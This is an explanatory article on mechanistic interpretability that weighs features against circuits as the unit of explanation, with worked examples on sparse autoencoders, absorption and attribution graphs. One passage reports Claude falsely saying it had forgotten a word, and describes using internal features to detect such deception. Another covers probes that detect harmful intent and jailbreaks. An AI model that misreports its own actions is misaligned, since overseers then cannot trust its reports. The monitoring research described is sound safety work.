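# Circuits or features as the unit for explaining how a neural network reaches its output

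## What features, circuits and traces are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Engineers choose the shape of the function and the training procedure, and training then sets the weights. Nobody designs the steps the trained network uses to turn input into output, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

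A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as that a picture contains a wheel or that a sentence is about Texas. A *circuit* is a set of network parts, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation, such as recognising a car from its wheels and windows. Researchers have built dictionaries of millions of features, but many of them think that a list of features, however long, leaves out how the network gets from one to the next. Other researchers would rather describe neurons and weights directly, or structures larger than any circuit.

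### One pass through a transformer

Most of this work concerns *transformers*, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin".

The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes through a series of layers, each with an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

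$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The plus signs matter most here. No block overwrites the stream; each one adds something to it. At any depth, then, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, and a researcher can split it back into those contributions. The stream itself does no processing. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information.

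Attention blocks contain several *heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions. In the Dallas prompt, the stream at the last token, "is", starts with no information about Dallas, and only attention can bring it in. Each head computes how strongly its position should draw on each earlier one and applies a fixed linear map to whatever it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations, the first determining where a head takes information from and the second determining what it takes.

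The MLP works on each position by itself. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the classic case, ReLU, it sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each number that comes out of $\sigma$ is the activation of one *neuron*, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The matrix $W_2$ fixes what each neuron adds to the stream when it is active.

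After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In a model with no layers, the token vectors would go straight to the final matrix. The model could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so it would need layers to produce "Austin".

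### Why single neurons seemed to mix concepts

Neurons are the natural place to start looking for features because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role in the computation. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

Some neurons respond to one recognizable kind of thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in image-recognition networks, chiefly InceptionV1. They found families of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and gave seven kinds of evidence for that interpretation. For one of these, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. But the same network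 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that excite it most show whiskers and shiny bonnets, rather than something subtle that cats and cars share. Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

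Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*, and they make connections hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues found a clue to where such neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this spreading *superposition*.

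The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do store features in overlapping directions. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were present most of the time, but stored all five when they were rare enough.

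Five features can share two dimensions only if the pairs that interfere most are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, with the arrows spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the two far ones. A threshold at 0.31 removes every false reading. But when two features whose arrows are 144 degrees apart are active, each partly cancels the other. Both readings drop to 0.19, below the threshold, while the reading along the arrow between them is 0.62, even though that arrow's feature is inactive.

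None of this proves that superposition is why neurons in large models seem to respond to unrelated features. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms. *Polysemantic* describes what a neuron responds to, and superposition is one explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Their model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model's average error is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the error is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite recent work that found MLP neurons easier to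 interpret than this history suggests.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If features are overlapping directions, one can try to recover them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a large one. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The list of directions is the *feature dictionary*, and it usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. An encoder calculates the strengths in one step, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b)+b_e)$. Training minimises

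$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The left-hand term punishes errors and the right-hand term punishes activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries.

Take an activation with two numbers and a dictionary with three features, with the constants set to zero:

- "US state": $d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$
- "city": $d_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6)$
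- "Korean text": $d_3 = (-1,\ 0)$

Let the activation be $x = (2,\ 1)$, and let the encoder measure $x$ along each feature's direction. It gets 2 for "US state", 1 for "city" and −2 for "Korean text", which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is exact, since $2(0.6, 0.8) + 1(0.8, -0.6) = (2, 1)$. Each number in $x$ mixes the two active features (the 2 is 1.2 from "US state" plus 0.8 from "city"), but the encoder's output has a separate entry for each feature. Strengths of 2.6, 1.8 and 1, in the same order, would also reconstruct $x$ exactly. Only the sparsity penalty favors the first set, because its strengths sum to 3 rather than 5.4.

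Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and closely studied one with 4,096 features. A person or another model later looks at the texts that activate a feature and proposes a label for it.

Training a dictionary this way ignores what the network later does with a feature, so Bricken and colleagues could use those later effects as an independent check on the features they found. It also limits what a dictionary can establish alone. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a trained autoencoder is evidence that a sparse description of the activations exists, but not that the description is unique or that its entries are the network's own concepts.

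### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is part of the full graph of a network's computations. Its *nodes* are parts such as attention heads, neurons or features, and its *edges* are the influences of one part on another. In InceptionV1, a researcher can find the edges by looking at the weights. For example, the car detector has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. In transformers, finding the edges takes one more step because layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream. Multiplying the output weights of an earlier part by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which act as a direct connection between the two.

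Weights show which influences are possible. To find out which ones matter on actual prompts, researchers intervene. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, put the common procedure into one formula:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output on prompt $x$, $z$ is the part under test, $z_1$ is its normal activation and $z_2$ is the activation the researcher substitutes. The difference, called the indirect effect, measures how much the output depended on that part.

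The two standard experiments differ in their choice of $z_2$. In *ablation*, $z_2$ is zero or the part's average activation over many inputs, which in effect removes the part. In *patching*, $z_2$ is the part's activation on another prompt. Suppose a researcher suspects that a part carries the information "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. Ablating it might lower the score for "Austin" from 14 to 9, an effect of 5, but any damage to the model's general ability to answer questions might do the same. Patching in the part's activation from a prompt about Oakland is a more specific test. If the score for "Austin" falls and the score for "Sacramento" rises, the part was carrying information about which state is meant.

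Even a clean result of this sort shows only that this change to this part altered the output on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish a unique location for the behaviour. They also point out that "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" mean different things in different papers. The meaning of "circuit" probably varies the most. Some researchers look for the parts that reproduce an ability over a whole set of prompts, which together make up a *general circuit*, while others look for the features that produced one answer to one prompt.

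### The record of a single run

A *trace* is a record of the steps that contributed to one output on one prompt. The main kind is the *attribution graph*, which links active features by weighted edges from the prompt to the output. Anthropic, which introduced it, describes tracing a model's "thoughts". Here the word means the internal steps between prompt and output, and implies nothing about consciousness.

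Comparing a network to an ordinary computer program helps to keep the terms apart. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables. Take a program that adds two-digit numbers. Its vocabulary is the list of variables: ones digit, tens digit, carry. Its source code is the rule: add the ones digits, carry 1 if the sum reaches ten, then add the tens digits and the carry. The record of a run on 57 + 39 is: 7 + 9 = 16, write 6, carry 1; 5 + 3 + 1 = 9; result 96.

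A feature dictionary is like a programming language's vocabulary, a general circuit is like a passage of source code, and a trace is like the record of one run. A program that subtracts could use the same vocabulary as one that adds. The record of adding 57 and 39 shows exactly what happened to those numbers, but a program that looked up each pair of digits in a table could leave much the same record. In their part of a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen therefore call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it can't directly show how the model computes $x + y$.

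The comparison between a network and a compiled program is loose in at least three places. First, a compiled program once had source code, but Chris Olah says of networks in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that "there was never anything like source code in the middle", so there may be no tidy text to recover. Second, program memory usually keeps one thing in one place, while a network in superposition does not, so even the list of variables has to be inferred. Third, a program produces its own log, whereas an attribution graph comes from a *replacement model*, a copy of the network in which more interpretable learned parts stand in for the MLP layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

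### From three claims to attribution graphs

The current programme goes back to *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published in March 2020. They made three claims: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions; that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously; and that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They called all three speculative, and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim. In practice they often treated single neurons as features, which worked fairly well in image models. Language models were harder. The 2021 work on transformers by Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLP layers, partly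 because the group had made so little progress with MLPs.

Sparse autoencoders offered a way past that obstacle. In autumn 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a dictionary of features for a one-layer model. A parallel effort, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), appeared within weeks of it. By May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had extracted dictionaries of up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Researchers then began studying how features connect. In March 2025 *Circuit Tracing*, also from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied them to another commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). That May, Anthropic released code for making these graphs on open models. By the time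 Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen wrote their part of the joint report, users of the public site Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

### Units of representation and units of explanation

People arguing about "the right unit" often conflate two questions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's short announcement of its dictionary work, presents features as better "units of analysis" than neurons, and that phrase could be read as an answer to either question.

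The question about representation is how to divide a network's activations into pieces. The candidates are neurons, features and larger geometric structures, judged by how well they reconstruct the activations and how clearly each piece can be understood. The question about explanation is what one has to describe to account for an output. The candidates are a list of active features, a circuit, a trace or some higher-level summary, and the test is whether the description correctly predicts what happens when the input or the network changes. *Zoom In* answered the first question with features and the second with circuits. Someone who thinks neurons are the better pieces can still explain outputs with circuits made of neurons. So evidence that features are readable doesn't count against circuits, nor does evidence that a list of features explains too little count against using features as parts.

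Accounts of features and circuits constrain each other. A circuit needs nodes, so a poor division of the activations will spoil any circuit built on it. Features may also depend on circuits. Olah observes that a line of code such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what `x` and `y` are, but that `x` and `y` get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them. Barez and colleagues report a more radical version of this idea, in which some features may not exist as separately represented objects and emerge only from the way the circuits run.

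## The case for features as the unit

Researchers who put features first think that a good account of circuits requires a good catalogue of features, because circuits connect features. Templeton and colleagues, who built the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote that a truly satisfactory analysis of its safety-relevant features would probably involve their circuits. But they expected the catalogue to be useful before those circuits were understood.

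### What a catalogue offers

The first argument is that features make better nodes for circuits than polysemantic neurons do. Templeton and colleagues checked that their features didn't just duplicate individual neurons. Of the features they sampled from their smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Some researchers still build circuits from neurons, however.

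They then tried features as the intermediate steps of a computation. Their prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Claude's answer was "Sacramento", and its likeliest wrong answer was "Albany". For each feature they estimated a contribution to the gap between the two scores:

$$a_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right).$$

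A feature's estimated contribution to the gap is its strength, $f_i(x)$, multiplied by the rate at which the gap changes as the residual stream moves along the feature's direction, $d_i$. The gradient gives this rate. If a feature has strength 3 and each unit along its direction widens the gap by 0.5, its estimated contribution is 1.5. Ablating the features one at a time gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.8.

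The five features with the largest ablation effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect if these features were steps towards the answer. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found only features for the input words or the output. A list of the most active features would have missed much of this, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. The features made good nodes, but the researchers had to measure effects on the output to choose them.

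The second argument is that changing a feature changes behaviour in a way its label predicts. In *feature steering*, a researcher sets a feature's strength while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed strength, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to programming errors, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Setting this feature to three times its highest observed strength made Claude give an error message for code that had no bug. When the code did have a bug, setting the feature to a large negative value made Claude give the output the code would have produced without the bug. Turning up a feature for addition made Claude say that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

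These results are better evidence than a plausible label. The researchers had interpreted the features from texts where they were active, and the interpretations correctly predicted the effects of steering on prompts where the features were inactive. But the steering strengths were several times higher than any the researchers had seen in normal use. Steering at such strengths shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces it that way.

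The third argument is that features can be used to monitor a model for deception even if nobody knows how the deception came about. In one test, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do on request, and Claude replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Setting it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. The researchers say they might not have predicted that this feature would matter. A *linear probe*, the usual alternative, is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can detect only a concept that someone has already chosen. Training a dictionary once provides millions of candidate features.

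A feature used as an alarm must be inactive when its concept is absent and active when it is present. Templeton and colleagues had good evidence that features are inactive when the concept is absent. Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand activations of each of four features, and the strong activations nearly always fitted the label. They found it harder to measure whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present. They also warned that knowing about lies differs from lying, so a deception feature may be active simply because the conversation is about deception.

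### The claim that a complete catalogue would describe the model

None of these arguments depends on the catalogue being complete. Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, criticised a more ambitious view that does in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many of their features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all, or the vast majority, that way. If the strong claim is true, and each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation, then a large enough catalogue would be a complete description of the model.

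This matters for safety because a plan known as *enumerative safety* involves listing every feature and then checking whether any is dangerous. Smith doubts many researchers would defend the full hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but thinks plans like this one depend on it.

Templeton and colleagues knew that their catalogue of Claude 3 Sonnet's features was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They thought there might be orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with the methods they had would take much more computing power than training the model had. To find a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, they expected to need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features.

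Smith objects to the idea of a definite list to complete, because it's unclear what counts as one concept. "Dog" might be a single feature or a combination of features for breeds, and "greyhound" raises the same problem. A bigger dictionary can also split one of the network's features into several. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with room to spare might learn nine entries, one for each combination, instead of the six features the model uses.

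The usual sparsity penalty would encourage a dictionary to use combined entries such as "red circle". Suppose "red" and "circle" are directions of length 1 at right angles. To represent a red circle, separate entries for the two would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single "red circle" entry of length 1, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A dictionary of combined entries therefore scores better in training, although it hides that colour and shape vary separately.

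Other objections concern how researchers interpret features. A program may use a variable that counts how many times a loop has run, and a network could have something similar. No collection of input texts would make the meaning of such a feature obvious, because it has meaning only within the procedure that uses it. Smith also studied features in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The examples in the dataset that activated these features most strongly suggested narrower meanings, so anyone who labelled the features from those examples would have missed what they did in the circuit.

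Smith's most radical objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched hundreds of moves ahead. The preference then comes from the whole search, and there may be no internal variable that contains the reason. Smith takes this idea of *tacit* representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If it applies to language models, the missing London boroughs don't prove that borough features are still to be found. It also suggests that circuits might come first, with features as an occasional by-product. Even where there is a feature for Arabic text, pointing to it doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic, which is the main complaint of those who prefer circuits.

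Defenders can accept much of this. Templeton and colleagues already allowed for concepts without a feature of their own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Smith thinks the weak version has good evidence behind it and that dictionaries can be useful even if the strong version is false. The difference between the versions matters most when someone wants a guarantee that a model is safe. They can conclude this from a catalogue with no worrying features only if everything worrying has a feature, whereas finding one worrying feature requires only that some worrying things do.

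### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries also have technical problems, some of which get worse with size. In *feature splitting*, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million entries, two in their dictionary of 4 million and eleven in their dictionary of 34 million. This may be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a "starts with L" feature that splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Both remain easy to recognise, and whether they are more useful than the original feature depends on the task.

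*Feature absorption* is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One entry looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (the maximum is 1, and both false alarms and misses lower the score). But it did not activate on the word "short". Another entry, for "short" itself, carried the information about the first letter instead.

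This happens for the same reason as in the red circle example. The word "short" always starts with S, so one entry that combines both facts incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate entries. The general "starts with S" entry stays in the dictionary and activates for other S-words, but not for "short". Ablating the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, which confirmed that this entry was supplying the first-letter information. When the part of the entry that pointed along the "starts with S" direction was removed first, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

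They also reproduced absorption in a case where they knew the right answer. They made artificial activations from four features at right angles and trained an autoencoder with four entries. When the features were active independently, it recovered all four perfectly. They then allowed feature 1 to be active only when feature 0 was, and changed nothing else. The entry for feature 0 now switched off whenever feature 1 was active, and the entry for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two directions. So a sparsity penalty and one concept that implies another are enough to cause absorption, even when the data isn't noisy and the features really are directions.

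Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a serious problem for the monitoring argument, because a general deception feature might look reliable on most examples but miss one kind of deception because that kind has its own entry. Adding entries to the dictionary could make such a gap more likely.

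The defenders' best reply is that the training objective can be changed. *Matryoshka* autoencoders train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, so the smallest must reconstruct activations without using the more specific entries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, otherwise pessimistic about dictionaries, thought this fairly small change had made substantial progress on absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest absorption could even be useful, since the mismatch it creates between an entry's encoder and its direction may reveal which concepts imply which others.

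### The cost of reconstruction error

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. To find out how much the unexplained variance matters, researchers can replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token.

The usual summary of this test can be misleading. "Loss recovered" is

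$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{dictionary}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $L$ is an average prediction error and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the error after setting the whole residual stream to zero at that layer. Suppose the model's normal error is 2, its error with the dictionary is 3, and its error with the stream at zero is 13. The score is $1 - 1/11$, or about 91%. It looks high because the comparison is with a model that barely works. For a capable language model, going from 2 to 3 is a huge loss.

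A more informative measure is how much training compute a model without the dictionary would need to do equally well. OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with only 10% of the compute. Many other dictionaries of that period probably did worse. Someone who wants to trace a circuit of features through the whole model may have to replace activations at many layers.

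Larger dictionaries would explain more of a model's activations, but perhaps only up to a point. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates what remains unexplained into features absent from the dictionary and two other kinds of error. For one layer of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the fitted trend levels off as the dictionary grows, with roughly 19% of the variance still unexplained.

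Defenders reply that a dictionary doesn't have to replace the model. Researchers can add the missing part back as an error term, as Chanin and colleagues did, which keeps the model's output unchanged while they study the features. This works for experiments on individual features but is less useful for a full explanation, because the error term may contain steps that nobody has interpreted. Researchers have also reduced the loss by fine-tuning a language model to work with its dictionary, though they are then explaining a slightly different model.

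### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct test of the monitoring argument. To detect harmful intent in messages to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, they compared linear probes, which use the whole residual stream, with probes that use only a few dictionary entries. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 from different datasets. The test prompts included *jailbreaks* (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards) that hadn't appeared in training, and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking the model to put a harmful text into capitals.

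The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training data well, and a probe with about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the dictionary to help most on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful entries should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

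Reconstruction error was part of the problem. On the new prompts, a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The team could not tell whether the dictionary had also failed to learn the relevant concepts, or whether "harmful intent" is not a basic concept for the model. They lowered the priority of fundamental research on dictionaries, citing other groups' disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that dictionary probes did worse on average than ordinary classifiers across many datasets.

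A linear probe is a direction in the residual stream, so its success supports the idea that people can monitor a model without understanding its mechanism, and even that useful information lies along directions. The catalogue of features, however, did badly as a place to find the right direction.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the negative results come from testing dictionaries on the wrong kind of task. In detecting harmful intent, for example, someone has already chosen and labelled the concept, so a method trained on those labels has an advantage. Dictionaries are more promising when nobody knows which concept to look for, as when an auditor wants to find out what is biasing a model's decisions.

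In the DeepMind study, for example, the team compared its harmful and harmless prompts and noticed that one of the dictionary entries that best separated them seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well, so the final comparison understates what the dictionary contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns and poor-quality data using simpler methods too. Peng and colleagues are right that discovery is a fairer test of dictionaries, but dictionaries still have to outperform other methods at it.

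### The position in 2026

The strong hypothesis has lost much of its support. Smith has since written that the essay should have called it wrong, not just possibly wrong, and now regards dictionaries as approximate tools for exploration. The remaining, more modest position is that many concepts have their own directions, that dictionaries can find ones nobody thought to look for, and that dictionary entries can serve as nodes in circuits. The paper by Peng and colleagues appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) continues the work on features as basic units.

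Even the modest position needs the entries to correspond to something in the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder, but a figure like the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet can't show by itself that a dictionary has the right entries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that entries that seem to have one meaning can have several, and that dictionaries contain redundant entries.

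One partial defence is that some of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from stopping training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares dictionaries that start from different random settings. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. Agreement between the dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and reached 0.73, where 1 would mean that every entry had an exact match. More agreement wouldn't prove the entries correct, though. The sparsity penalty rewards absorption in every run, so two dictionaries could share the same wrong entries.

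## The case for circuits as the unit

Templeton and colleagues could list the features active when Claude answered "Sacramento", but they had to measure effects on the output to find out which ones mattered. People who favour circuits think this is typical. Their argument has three premises:

1. To explain an output is to give the steps that produced it, and to say what the output would have been if one of those steps had gone differently.
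2. A list of active features, even a complete and well-labelled one, doesn't contain that information.
3. A circuit does contain it.

If all three are true, an explanation of an output has to describe a circuit. The explanation may well include features, but listing them is not enough.

### Two networks with the same features

What a feature list leaves out is easiest to see in very small networks. For example, two networks might each receive a number $x$ and compute the features $A = x$ and $B = A$. One outputs $2B$ and the other outputs $2A$.

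| | $A$ | $B$ | Output | Output with $B$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that outputs $2B$ | $x$ | $x$ | $2x$ | 0 |
| Network that outputs $2A$ | $x$ | $x$ | $2x$ | $2x$ |

For $x = 3$, both features equal 3 in both networks, and both outputs are 6. The same agreement holds for every other input, so no amount of testing on inputs will tell the networks apart, and neither will a perfect record of their features. Setting $B$ to zero separates them at once. (Setting $A$ to zero would not, because $B$ copies $A$ and both outputs would fall to zero.)

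These two networks both output $(2-c)A + cB$, with different values of $c$. Every network of this form has the same features and the same outputs, but setting $B$ to zero gives $(2-c)x$, which depends on $c$. The activations don't show $c$, because it is the weight of the edge from $B$ to the output.

The difference between the two networks matters even though they do the same thing on every input, because deleting $B$ breaks only one of them. Also, in a real network, two features may agree only on the inputs tested so far. If $A$ and $B$ differed on some other input, the two networks would give different answers.

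Defenders of features can reasonably reply by defining features more strictly. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. On that definition, $B$ isn't a feature of the network that outputs $2A$, so the two feature lists differ after all. But nobody can apply the definition by looking at activations alone. A researcher has to change $B$ and observe what happens downstream, which is also how one finds an edge in a circuit, so the stricter definition of a feature already includes part of the circuit.

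Even a list of features with their effects on the output can omit how the features affect each other. For example, in another network, $A$ and $B$ each read $x$ directly from the input, and the output is twice the smaller of the two. For positive $x$, its features and output again match those of the chain that outputs $2B$. Setting either $A$ or $B$ to zero makes the output zero in both networks. But setting $A$ to zero also makes $B$ zero in the chain, while $B$ stays at $x$ in the other network.

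### Mechanisms in philosophy

The premise about explanation has a long history in the philosophy of science. In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists often explain things by describing mechanisms, and that a mechanism consists of both entities and activities. At a synapse, where one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include release and binding. Listing the molecules without these activities would not explain how the signal crosses.

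In a neural network, features are natural candidates for the entities, and the activities are the operations that compute one feature from another. The two toy networks have the same entities but different activities.

Not every explanation works this way, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations by statistical relevance (ice cream sales rise with temperature), by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and by general law. They then define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that have four properties:

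- *Model-level*: they concern the network itself, and not the larger product around it, with its prompts and tools.
- *Ontic*: they refer to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: they follow a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show them to be wrong.

A list of active features looks more like an explanation by statistical relevance. It is informative that the California feature tends to be active when the answer is "Sacramento", but this doesn't give the chain of steps that leads to the answer. So anyone who accepts this definition of the field accepts most of the argument for circuits, though someone who only wants an alarm for dangerous prompts doesn't need to accept the definition.

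The same paper separates two standards for a good explanation. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps match the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first state the stronger standard as a comparison of activations layer by layer. That isn't quite strong enough, because $A$ and $B$ take the same values in both toy networks, so a description of the network that outputs $2B$ would pass as an explanation of the one that outputs $2A$. Later in the paper they add that the causal structure has to match at each stage, which rules out that description.

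### Induction heads

Researchers had identified circuits well before they had large feature dictionaries. One of the earliest found in language models consists of two attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. If "cat sat" appeared earlier in a text and "cat" has just appeared again, the heads make "sat" more likely to come next.

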